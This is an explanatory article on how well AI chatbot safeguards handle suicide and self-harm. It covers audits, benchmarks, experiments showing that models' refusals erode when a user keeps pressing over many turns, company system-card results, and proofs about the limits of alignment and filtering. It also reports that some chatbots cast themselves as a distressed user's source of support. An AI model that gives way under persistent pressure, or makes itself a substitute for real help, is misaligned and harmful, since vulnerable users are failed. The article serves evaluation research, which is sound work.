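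Psychologists could not read all 20,000 conversations, so the researchers had another language model check each one four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When this model flagged a conversation that Ash's classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement. In September, one flag in four runs was enough for the psychologists to review a conversation. That produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so the researchers required three flags for December.

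The judge flagged 800 conversations that the classifier had not, and the psychologists confirmed risk in 80 of them. In 77 of the 80, Ash's own reply had offered crisis resources. Neither safeguard acted in the other three, which all involved self-injury without suicidal intent. The psychologists found no conversation with suicide risk in which both safeguards had failed.

One layer can make up for another. The classifier did not flag the shapes and colours in the user's private code, but the model had the user's earlier explanation and gave crisis resources. Conversely, when someone describes suicidal thoughts from years ago, the model may sensibly continue the conversation without a crisis message, and the banner can still appear.

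Ash's model caught 96% of the confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, so the two layers' misses overlapped less than their shared reliance on the text might suggest. That figure is probably too high, because a conversation could join the 80 only if the judge, another language model reading the same text, flagged the risk. No psychologist would have seen a message at this stage if it was so indirect that the classifier, Ash's model and the judge all missed it.

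The audit also can't show whether the two layers fail independently. The psychologists did not review the conversations that the classifier caught, so we don't know how often the model failed in them. If the user had never explained the code, both layers would have received the same meaningless shapes.

### From three misses to a failure rate

Three missed cases in 20,000 conversations is 0.015%, or 150 per million. The true rate is likely somewhat higher, because in December the psychologists did not see any conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice. A rate of 0.028% would mean 280 missed cases per million.

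These figures still depend on the judge. To look for cases it had missed, clinicians read a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing how the judge or the classifier had labeled them. They found six that involved real risk. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each.

Finding no misses in 600 is reassuring, but 600 is a small sample for something this rare. The researchers could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below 0.50% of all conversations, or 5,000 per million. This upper limit is more than 30 times the rate they observed.

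Six of the 600 conversations, or 1%, involved any risk. If Ash missed cases in 0.50% of all conversations, which is the upper limit, it would be failing in about half of those where someone was in danger. The six cases alone give a similar result, because a safeguard that catches six out of six could still have a true success rate as low as 54%.

Nothing in the audit suggests that Ash performs anywhere near that badly, but ruling it out would take a lot of work. To lower the upper limit to the observed 0.015%, clinicians would have to read 20,000 random conversations and find no misses. At five minutes each, that would take one reader almost 1,700 hours, and someone would have to consider repeating the review after the next change to the model.

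The random sample also gives a rough idea of how Ash would do with the classifier alone. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations involved real risk, there were about 200, and the classifier missed at least 80 of them. That estimate is based on only six cases, so the true share could easily be half or double that. But a company that relied only on a classifier like this one would miss far more than three conversations in 20,000.

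The researchers' ties to Ash's maker matter less for the benchmarks, because the prompts are public and anyone can rerun the tests. But outsiders can't check the psychologists' decisions on the 80 conversations, because the conversations are, for good reason, private. Ash's users also come to it for mental health support, and those who agreed to share their data may differ from those who did not. Ash's miss rate therefore can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT, where a conversation about suicide might start while someone is getting help with homework.

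The benchmark comparison has a different weakness, because Stamatis and colleagues tested the general-purpose models without the classifiers and other safeguards that their makers add to the finished products. They also tested Ash without its classifier and banner, so the comparison between models was fair, but it does not show how the products would have compared. Companies have since replaced the models, and by September 2026 researchers were testing GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5.

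### After the user says no

The audit treated a conversation as safe once crisis resources appeared in it. Stamatis and colleagues warn elsewhere in their paper that scoring replies for hotline text alone can mislead, since good clinical engagement is more than a crisis script. The user may also decline the redirection. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how 17 chatbots from eight companies respond when this happens.

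The safety tests consisted of 2,550 scripted conversations. In each, a simulated user began by disclosing suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user turned it down, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply, and almost all of those recommendations named a specific resource. By contrast, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) described research, reported the same month, in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. One possible reason for the difference is that the scripted users in the 17-chatbot study disclosed their thoughts openly, which makes the need for a referral hard to miss.

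The 17 chatbots varied widely in how they responded after the first refusal of outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it immediately, continuing through an average of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of a possible ten. A benchmark that tested only first replies would have given these two models the same score.

The persistent chatbot was not necessarily the safer one. Once the subject had changed, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help, although they rarely recommended it again. However, chatbots that gave up sooner tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is the opposite of what suicide prevention courses teach people to do, namely connect a person with help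 rather than become that help themselves.

When the user had expressed an intention to act, chatbots kept recommending help through only 1.26 more refusals, on average, than when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. But the odds that they would return to the recommendation after the change of subject were about ten times as high.

Nepal and colleagues compared an older and a newer version of five chatbots, and in all five the newer version persisted less. Persistence fell slightly in the Gemini line, which started near the maximum, and in the two Claude lines, which started near zero. It fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines. The researchers tested the models without system prompts, so the apps people use may behave differently. They also say they cannot tell from their data why persistence fell.

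They also leave open how persistent a chatbot should be. Someone who has declined a crisis line nine times will probably not accept it because a chatbot mentions it a tenth time. A person trained in suicide prevention would try to find out why they keep declining. The chatbots urged users to seek outside help in 8,818 replies after a refusal, but asked what stood in the way in only 173 of them.

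## Long conversations: a 2026 experiment and OpenAI's repairs

Many safety tests score only a chatbot's first reply, but a person in distress may keep writing for hours. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges", and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT refers a person to a crisis line at the first sign of suicidal intent, but much later in the same conversation it may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The Raines allege a similar sequence, though they also say ChatGPT often gave no warning even at the start.

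According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Anthropic has publicly described the same difficulty. They attribute it mainly to users who slowly persuade the model to bypass its rules over a long conversation or several sessions. In OpenAI's example, a user could reach the same point without intending to, just by continuing to talk.

Longer conversations are more likely to include an unsafe reply partly because they contain more replies. If every reply had a 2% chance of being unsafe, whatever came before it, 64% of conversations with 50 replies would contain at least one unsafe reply, even though the fiftieth would be as safe as the first. OpenAI was admitting to a more serious problem, that the later replies are themselves less safe.

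### Why later replies might be less safe

One possible cause is that safety training mostly uses short exchanges. Salmani and Lewis (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that most such training relies on single harmful requests and rates each reply in isolation. This gives a model many examples of refusing a first request but few of refusing a tenth. The explanation is plausible and fits OpenAI's description, but neither OpenAI's account nor the paper reports a direct test, which would compare two otherwise identical models, one of them also trained on long conversations.

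Early messages may also lose influence as a conversation grows. Salmani and Lewis cite earlier research showing that models use information in long texts unevenly, so a disclosure near the start might have little effect on a reply hundreds of messages later. ChatGPT also shortens very long chats, which can remove the disclosure, though nobody has shown how many failures in conversations about self-harm this accounts for.

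The tone of the conversation so far may also weaken safeguards. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of everything above it, including its own earlier replies. After an hour of warm agreement, it is likely to keep agreeing, and after one partial concession, it is likely to make another. Saltz and Leibowicz add that training on human ratings already favours agreeable replies, which can mean false validation for someone who is suicidal. Earlier research gives decent support for the general tendency to agree with users, but its role in weakening self-harm safeguards is still an inference.

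### An experiment with a user who won't give up

In September 2026 Salmani and Lewis of Ontario Tech University reported an experiment on three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. They used two harmful requests that were not about self-harm, one for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional and one for dangerous information about weapons.

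A second copy of the same model played the user and kept pursuing the original request. It used none of the usual tricks for getting around safeguards, such as coded text or invented personas. The researchers have withheld the requests and transcripts to limit misuse.

They measured conversations by depth, counting the opening request as depth 0. The chatbot's replies fall at odd depths, so depth 11 is its sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. For the short conversations, they generated two alternatives at every step and followed all of them, which gave 2,048 complete paths by depth 11. They did this ten times for each model and request.

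Doing the same to depth 101 would have meant about 2.5 × 10^30 paths. For the long conversations they instead followed 2,500 single paths for each model and request. Llama Guard 4, a classifier made by Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe. These are the shares it labelled safe:

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
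| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The first-reply figures are rough because they come from only 20 replies, two from each of ten branching runs, so 85% means 17 safe replies. But no plausible error in the starting point could account for a drop to 15%.

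That 15% is a share of replies, not conversations, and it includes replies from conversations that had already gone wrong. Since 85% of Gemma's last replies to the medical request were unsafe, at least 85% of those conversations failed at some point, and probably more.

Safety began to fall at around depth 3 or 4, and in every row of the table at least two-thirds of the total drop had occurred by the sixth reply. The pattern Salmani and Lewis found looks more like a model refusing once and then complying when someone asks again than like the breakdown OpenAI had described, which came after many messages over a long time. This is mildly good news for testers, because a test with six replies would have caught most of the drop.

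The drop by the second reply can't be due to early messages fading, because the conversation is only three messages long at that point. The model's tendency to follow its own earlier replies doesn't explain the first concession well either, since those replies were usually refusals. Training on single requests and a tendency to give way to insistent users both fit the early drop better.

Earlier exchanges may affect the chatbot's replies more as a conversation goes on. As the long conversations continued, the classifier labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe, and after depth 30 to 40 the share was near or above half much of the time. Yet the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. If the model had been reacting only to the latest message, its replies should have improved as the messages became milder. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions, which were still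 in the text, made later replies more likely to follow the same pattern.

An effect like that can be large. In the earlier illustration, every reply had the same 2% chance of being unsafe, so the fiftieth was as safe as the first. If one unsafe reply instead made all later replies unsafe, only 36% of conversations would still be safe at the fiftieth reply.

The researchers qualify this explanation. A message that the classifier labels safe may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly, through an innocent-looking follow-up question. The classifier may also rate a reply as more harmful when the conversation around it contains many adversarial requests. Because the number of messages, the user's persistence and the model's own concessions all grow together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

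Two further experiments could help show whether the length of a conversation or the model's own earlier concessions weaken its refusals. Researchers could fill a conversation with fifty harmless exchanges and then make the harmful request once. If the model refused as firmly as it does at the start, length alone would not be the problem. They could also replace the model's concessions with refusals in a conversation that had gone wrong, and see whether the model went back to refusing in its next reply. Both experiments would take fairly few resources with models that anyone can run.

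### What small open models can show

The experiment contradicts the common inference that a model scoring near 100% on single-message tests will be safe throughout a conversation. That inference failed for three models from three developers.

The experiment cannot tell us how often ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would fail. The three models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Salmani and Lewis tested them without the other components of a finished product. In ChatGPT, a classifier might block an unsafe reply after the model had produced it. OpenAI made GPT-OSS-20B, but it is a different model from any that runs in ChatGPT.

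The simulated user is also a poor stand-in for a person in crisis, who might mention suicide, take it back, talk about school for an hour and then bring up suicide again. Such a person pushes less hard than the simulated user did, which should make the model's task easier. But the danger is harder to notice, because there may be no message that looks like an attack.

All three models did worse on the medical request than on the weapons request, possibly because medical questions are so often legitimate that it is harder to tell a helpful reply from a harmful one. Self-harm has the same difficulty. But companies have put more work into suicide than into most other subjects, so the medical figures could easily overstate the problem for self-harm.

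Larger models can get better at withstanding repeated pressure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September, describes tests in which automated attackers read the model's answers and adjust their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in every one of a set number of attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones used in its training.

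The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included mental health benchmarks with simulated adversarial users. Such testing is much closer than a list of single prompts to what Salmani and Lewis recommend.

### The October 2025 update

OpenAI's first large repair came on 3 October 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's default model. The company published results later that month, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds two tests that check only whether a reply contains content the company prohibits. The last column shows how far the share of failing replies fell:

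| Test | August model | October model | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard self-harm and suicide conversations: reply as OpenAI intended | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Self-harm intent: no prohibited content | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Self-harm instructions: no prohibited content | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |

The update helped on all three, though least on requests for instructions, where 11% of replies still contained prohibited content. Automated graders produced these scores. OpenAI also had clinicians compare the new model with the older GPT-4o on hard suicide and self-harm conversations, and they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model. The company estimated that replies that did not fully meet its standard fell by 65% in actual use.

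OpenAI built a separate test set for long conversations from real-world scenarios, choosing ones likely to produce failures. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on this set. That is higher than the 91% in the table, but the two sets contain different conversations, so it doesn't mean that long conversations had become safer than others.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether reliability refers to single replies or whole conversations. If 95% of replies were safe and failures were independent, only about 36% of 20-reply conversations would be safe throughout, so a 95% rate for whole conversations would be a much stronger result.

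The 9% rate at which the model falls short comes from deliberately hard conversations, so it can't be applied to ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that 150,000 of every hundred million weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Taking 9% of that group gives 13,500 people a week, but this is not a reliable estimate of how many people the model fails.

Suppose that only one in a hundred of those 150,000 people has a conversation as hard as the ones in the test, and that the model fails 9% of them and 0.1% of everybody else. Then it fails about 280 people. If half of them have conversations that hard, it fails about 6,800. The test can't show which of these is closer, because it contains no information about how common hard conversations are. (Nor does every failure put someone in danger, since a reply can fall short of OpenAI's standard in minor ways.)

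A chatbot's failure rate on test prompts can differ widely from its failure rate in real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues found harmful content in 10% of the replies that Ash, a mental-health chatbot, gave to one set of test prompts. At that rate, they would have found about 20 failures in the roughly 200 real conversations with risk in their audit, but they found three. The comparison is loose because the audit looked for missing crisis resources rather than harmful content. Still, it is a reason not to estimate real failures by multiplying a test failure rate by the number of conversations.

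Hard tests can also mislead in the other direction. OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models already handled badly, so the score would not reflect a kind of failure that nobody had noticed, however often it happened.

### How safety summaries work

The October update dealt mainly with single conversations. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT on Monday that they want to die, then opens a new chat on Wednesday and asks something that looks ordinary. Without access to Monday's conversation, even a perfectly trained model would have no reason for caution. OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 to address this case.

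In this example, one model writes a note about the warning signs after Monday's conversation, and the system gives ChatGPT the note on Wednesday if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT then uses the note to interpret the request, and its training should lead it to withhold dangerous details, calm the situation or suggest something safer. The notes expire after a limited time, and OpenAI says they are not meant to personalise ChatGPT or serve as long-term memory.

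Each of these steps can fail. If the first model misses the signs on Monday, there will be no note on Wednesday. The system also has to recognise when a note is relevant to a request that looks harmless on its own, and OpenAI's post doesn't explain how it does this. If it looks only at the new request, it may miss the cases the notes are meant for. If it supplies notes too readily, ChatGPT could respond too cautiously to ordinary questions from someone who had one bad evening, for as long as the notes last.

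OpenAI tested the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual errors matter because they can affect later conversations. If a note attributed a fictional character's thoughts to the novelist, for example, ChatGPT would be cautious with the novelist for no reason. The scores cover only notes the system wrote, so they don't measure how often it failed to write one when it should have.

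The time limit is a compromise too. It keeps an old crisis from affecting every later request, but when a note expires, the model may lose a record of past suicide attempts, which matter for judging risk long afterwards. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create notes and how long the model should consider them, but the company hasn't published the time limit.

The summaries also reduce users' privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz observe that people expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, while preventing suicide often requires sharing information. A summary shares little, since it informs ChatGPT and not another person, but it still records something the user may have hoped to leave behind in an earlier chat. OpenAI found that, at least in ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

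### What a gain of 50% means

OpenAI reported that "safe-response performance improved by 50%" in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. Across separate conversations, the gain was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI did not give the starting rate for either improvement.

Without the underlying rates, the reported gains don't show how many failures remain. A 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe replies rose from 20% to 30%, leaving 70 failures in every 100 replies, or from 60% to 90%, leaving ten.

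If the rate of safe replies rose by half, it must have started at two-thirds or lower, because it can't exceed 100%. That would mean at least a third of replies in the long test conversations were not the intended safe ones before the update. By the same reasoning, the starting rate for separate conversations would have been at most 72%. If OpenAI instead meant that the number of failures fell by half, the starting rate could have been anything.

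The limit is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim, seven months earlier, of over 95% reliability in long conversations. A model at 95% cannot improve by half. The May tests must have been harder or measured something different, and OpenAI did design them for cases where risk becomes clear only over time. The earlier result was probably real, but it covered a narrower problem than "long conversations" suggests.

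### The system cards of 2026

The cards published since then give actual rates for some tests. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* compares six versions of its models on difficult self-harm conversations drawn from real use. GPT-5.3 Instant gave safe replies 84.6% of the time and the original GPT-5.5 Instant 84.4%. Updates to GPT-5.5 Instant raised its rate to 87.5% in May and 93.7% in June. The August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93.4% and 93.2%.

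Failures on this test fell from 15.6% to 6.3% within one model's lifetime, mostly with the June update, and then stayed about level. OpenAI cautions against comparing these scores with those in older cards because its tests and graders change. The scores therefore can't be compared with the October 2025 results, even though some of the numbers are similar.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all the safety evaluations in Astra's September card. One set, particularly relevant to long conversations, covers cases where typically no single message reveals the user's intent but the whole conversation can. OpenAI ran these tests with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines signals from several conversations, and reported significant gains on every set. It also reported better results on self-harm for users under 18.

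Progress at Anthropic has been less even. *Section 8*, an online summary of one of the company's earlier 2026 cards, reports that Claude Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. It attributes the improvement to updated graders, which check for elements such as referral to crisis support, so it isn't clear how much of the 30-point gain comes from better replies and how much from a change in the scoring.

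Anthropic then found some regressions in how its next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It says it largely dealt with these by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own website. In the autumn 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that, on harmful requests in general, the model gave undesirable replies to single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Safety instructions in the system prompt again improved the results.

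A model's developer can fix a regression quickly by rewriting the system prompt, which doesn't require retraining the model. But the fix applies only where that prompt is used. A company that builds its own product on Claude writes its own instructions, and unless those address the same problem, its users get the model's underlying behaviour. For a related reason, Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt, to see more clearly what the model tends to do by itself. The prompt also comes at the very start of the conversation, so if early text does lose influence, the fix could weaken over a long chat. Testing the same conversations at different lengths, with and without the prompt, would show whether it does.

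OpenAI's 93% and Anthropic's 94% should not be used to rank the two companies, because each company chooses its own conversations and its own definition of a good reply. The study of 17 chatbots is a better basis for comparison because it put models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the same scripted conversations. The differences between companies in that study were very large.

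## What can be proved about the limits of guardrails

OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced the failures they measure, and better training may reduce them further. Testing can't establish whether the failures could ever reach zero because it covers only the conversations tested, whereas a proof can cover every conversation if its assumptions hold. Since 2023 researchers have proved limits on what safety training, filters and written rules can guarantee, though the most important argument for self-harm doesn't depend on a theorem.

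### When two people send the same words

A safeguard that uses only the text of a conversation cannot be right for both a novelist and a person in danger if they send a chatbot exactly the same messages. It has to treat them alike, and answering would fail the person in danger while redirecting would fail the novelist.

Suppose that 1,000 people send a chatbot the same transcript and 20 of them are at risk. If the chatbot answers them all, it misses 20 cases, and if it redirects them all, it raises 980 false alarms. Redirecting half of them at random would produce, on average, ten missed cases and 490 false alarms. A more intelligent model would do no better, because nothing in the transcript distinguishes the two groups.

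The better choice depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Redirecting everyone does less harm overall if one missed case is worse than 49 false alarms. Many people would accept that ratio when a life may be at stake, but it is a judgement about harm that no one can settle from the transcript.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, similarly recommends that Claude imagine the same message arriving from 1,000 different users, because its replies are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic wants Claude to decline some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others. It would let Claude answer other requests even if most senders meant harm, because they could do little damage or the answer is very useful to everyone else.

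Anthropic also argues that someone who gives a false reason takes on at least part of the responsibility for the harm that follows. This is reasonable when a person lies to get help hurting somebody else, but much less reassuring for self-harm, where the person who lies is also the one the safeguard should protect.

The argument requires only a transcript that either someone at risk of self-harm or someone not at risk could plausibly have written, so that the risk is uncertain from the words alone. It therefore holds even though two people almost never write the same long conversation.

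More context can reduce that uncertainty. Suppose that ten of the 20 people at risk had sent an earlier message suggesting despair, and so had 49 of the other 980. A chatbot that redirected only those 59 people would miss ten cases and raise 49 false alarms. If one missed case counts as much as 50 false alarms, the total harm would be 549 units, compared with 980 for redirecting everyone. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to provide roughly this kind of context, but they can't help the ten people at risk who had written nothing to set them apart.

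The chatbot could also ask why the person wants to know, but that helps only if the two give different answers.

Partial answers, which OpenAI began training for with GPT-5, may be a better option. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the company's paper on that training, has a "dual-use" category for requests that seem legitimate but could be harmful depending on the operational detail. A chatbot might help the novelist with a character's grief, leave out anything a reader could act on, and mention a crisis line. The novelist loses some detail and the person in danger gets less information that could hurt them, so either mistake does less harm.

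It is unclear how much a partial answer reduces the risk. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a study of how models handle dual-use requests, suggests that removing procedural detail does not necessarily remove the risk. OpenAI's paper assigned each prompt's intent from the prompt alone, so the novelist and the person in danger would get the same label if they sent the same prompt. The scores therefore can't measure how often a partial answer reached someone at risk.

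### When training makes a behaviour rare

Safety training makes harmful replies less likely, but the model may still be able to produce them. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves what can follow if a harmful behaviour becomes very rare but does not disappear.

They treat the model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one ill behaved. The probability P that the model gives to any piece of text is then

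P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the probability under the ill-behaved component and P₊ the probability under the well-behaved one. The weight α is the ill-behaved component's share before any prompt. Each sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the model's alignment is the average score of the next sentence it would write.

One can always split a model into two components on paper, for example by putting the ruder sources of its training data in one and the politer sources in the other. The strong assumptions are about how the components behave. The ill-behaved one must have an average score no higher than some negative number, γ, whatever the prompt. Its text must also remain distinguishable from the other component's at a steady rate, β, however long the conversation gets.

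A prompt changes the weights. If the text so far is more likely under one component than under the other, that component gains influence over the next sentence. Theorem 1 shows that as long as α is above zero, some prompt will bring the model's average score below γ + ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. In sentences, the length that guarantees this is

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Suppose log(1/α) is 20, β is 10 and ε is 0.1. The ill-behaved component then starts with a weight of about one in 485 million. But one sentence can multiply the odds in its favour by e^10, or about 22,000, so two sentences can give the two components roughly equal weight. The other two terms bring the total to about 2.4 sentences.

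Further training that makes the behaviour another thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence to this figure. By another of the paper's theorems, generating 1,000 replies and choosing the best adds the same amount. Under these assumptions, only reducing α to exactly zero gives complete protection.

Theorem 2 adds preset instructions, such as a system prompt. If the instructions are n sentences long, the guaranteed length becomes

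(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/δ) + log 4) + (β′/β) × n + (σ/β) × √(n/δ) + 1

Here β′ is an upper limit on how quickly text separates the components, where β is the lower limit, and σ measures how much the separation varies. The result holds with probability 1 − δ. With δ at 0.1, β′/β at 1.5 and σ/β at 0.35, ten sentences of instructions raise the figure from 2.4 to about 22. These are the guaranteed lengths for other amounts of instruction:

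| Sentences of instructions | Guaranteed length, in sentences | The same, if the behaviour starts 1,000 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 21.9 | 22.6 |
| 100 | 164.4 | 165.1 |

Longer instructions appear to help much more than making bad behaviour rarer. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could therefore, in theory, serve as a guardrail.

But the lengths are upper bounds. If the assumptions hold, some prompt of 22 sentences will work, and a much shorter one may work too. In an experiment with Meta's Llama 2, a default set of instructions delayed the change in behaviour by only about one sentence, while the formula adds 3.6 sentences for a single sentence of instructions. The real protection can therefore be much weaker than the table indicates.

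The values are also rough. The ratios of 1.5 and 0.35 come from measurements on Llama 2 in which β was about 20, not 10. Across the paper's suggested ranges for α and β, the length without instructions runs from about one sentence to seven. The researchers could not extract a model's real ill-behaved component, so they trained a second model to stand in for it. They studied agreeableness and anti-immigration views, and Llama 2 is now several generations old. The numbers therefore illustrate the formula but don't describe how any current chatbot handles self-harm.

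In the same experiments, a version of the model without safety training had a β about five times smaller. The researchers therefore conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to separate from good behaviour, and the second effect works against the first. Suppose training moved a model from a log(1/α) of 4 and a β of 2 to the values of 20 and 10 used above. The behaviour would start almost nine million times rarer, yet the guaranteed length would fall from 3.8 sentences to 2.4.

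The theorem's main limit for people in distress is that it proves only that a prompt that can overcome the guardrails exists. An attacker can search for one, but a frightened person writing about their evening is not looking for one. According to the theory, each well-behaved reply also makes the next one more likely, so the user needs more text to elicit a bad reply. But the weakening that Salmani and Lewis measured began even though the first replies were mostly refusals, so this effect is evidently not strong enough on its own.

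The framework also gives each sentence one score, regardless of who reads it. A reply that is useful to the novelist but dangerous to somebody else has no single correct score. The tradeoff between helping the novelist and protecting the other reader would remain even in a model with no ill-behaved component.

### A filter weaker than the model it guards

A company that can't remove a behaviour from its model can put a classifier in front of it to block harmful prompts. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on classifiers that run much faster than the model.

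A filter could stop every harmful prompt by stopping every prompt, so the proof requires it to let harmless ones through with high probability. It shows that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that hide a message until a computer has done a set amount of work. In the proof, the model has time to do that work but the filter does not. Cryptographers have good candidates for such puzzles, but nobody has proved that they are as hard to open as they seem.

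Here, "cannot tell" means that the filter must treat the two kinds of prompt in almost the same way. If it passes 99% of the harmless prompts, it will also pass about 99% of the harmful ones, and if it is strict enough to stop half of the harmful prompts, it will also stop about half of the harmless ones. The novelist and the person in danger pose a similar problem, but their messages are identical, so no amount of computing could separate them. The prompts in the proof do differ, and a slower, more powerful filter could find the difference.

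Companies could in principle use such a filter, but they have reasons not to. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) point out that large filters add delay and cost. Llama Guard 4, the classifier Salmani and Lewis used to label replies, has about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading chatbots have. In the paper's first version, Ball and colleagues also asked how anyone would check a filter as powerful as the model, and why a company that trusted the filter would not use it in place of the model.

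The theorem is about a model that the researchers designed for the proof, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The proof shows that some model defeats every weaker filter, but not that every model does, or that any particular chatbot already has the behaviour needed to do so. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore too strong.

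The researchers reply that weaknesses that seem artificial have become real ones before. Specialists had regarded a flaw in contracts on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum as a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it to take more than $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason to worry about determined attackers, but a much weaker reason to expect failures with people in distress, who have not designed their messages to defeat a filter.

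People can still get past a filter without trying to, as the Ash user with a private code did. But the proof concerns a filter that protects against a dangerous model, whereas Ash's model detected what its classifier had missed.

A second theorem shows that a filter on the model's replies can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, but only when harm is hard to recognise from the reply. Ball and colleagues accept that an answer is easy to filter if anyone can easily judge it to be harmful. Both situations arise with self-harm. A filter can probably recognise detailed instructions, but it may be impossible to tell until later whether a sympathetic and apparently harmless reply will leave a particular reader safer.

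### Rules that no program can apply exactly

Even with unlimited computing power, a guardrail could not perfectly enforce some rules. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that no algorithm can always judge text by its meaning when the text may describe a program, though they noted that this does not strictly apply to real systems with limited inputs and memory. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) have since worked out which rules allow a perfect guardrail.

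Here, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that checks the prompt and the output, then either blocks the output or passes it. A perfect guard blocks everything the policy forbids and passes everything it permits. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, since a guard can meet the first by blocking everything or the second by passing everything.

A policy is decidable if some procedure always finishes and correctly reports whether any given text is forbidden. A ban on texts that contain a phrase from a fixed list is decidable, because a program can search the text for each phrase. The standard example of an undecidable question is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing's work of the 1930s established that no single procedure can answer this for every program. Running the program and waiting doesn't work, because a program that is still running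 after a year may or may not stop later.

Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce every finite string of text, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable. One direction is simple, because a procedure that decides the policy can serve as the guard.

Conversely, suppose somebody has a perfect guard and wants to know whether a certain text is forbidden. They can try every prompt with every possible setting of the model's random choices, in order, until the model produces that text. The search always ends because every text is a possible output. They then give the text and its prompt to the guard, which determines whether the text is forbidden. This procedure decides the policy, so if the policy is undecidable, there can be no perfect guard.

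Any guard for an undecidable policy must be wrong about infinitely many texts. If it made only finitely many mistakes, someone could correct them with a list of exceptions and have a perfect guard, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. So if a guard blocks everything forbidden, it must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

These limits do not apply to a list of banned phrases, which a guard can enforce perfectly, but such a list would be a poor rule for self-harm. It would block a nurse's lecture notes that quoted one of the phrases, and it would miss the Ash user's private code. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that clear rules make violations easier to identify but "often fail to anticipate every situation". That is partly why Anthropic generally prefers to train judgement.

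A rule against causing harm is much closer to what people want. Amer and colleagues study a rule forbidding any message that leads its reader to a harmful action. They assume that the reader can carry out any program contained in a message, perfectly and with unlimited time and memory.

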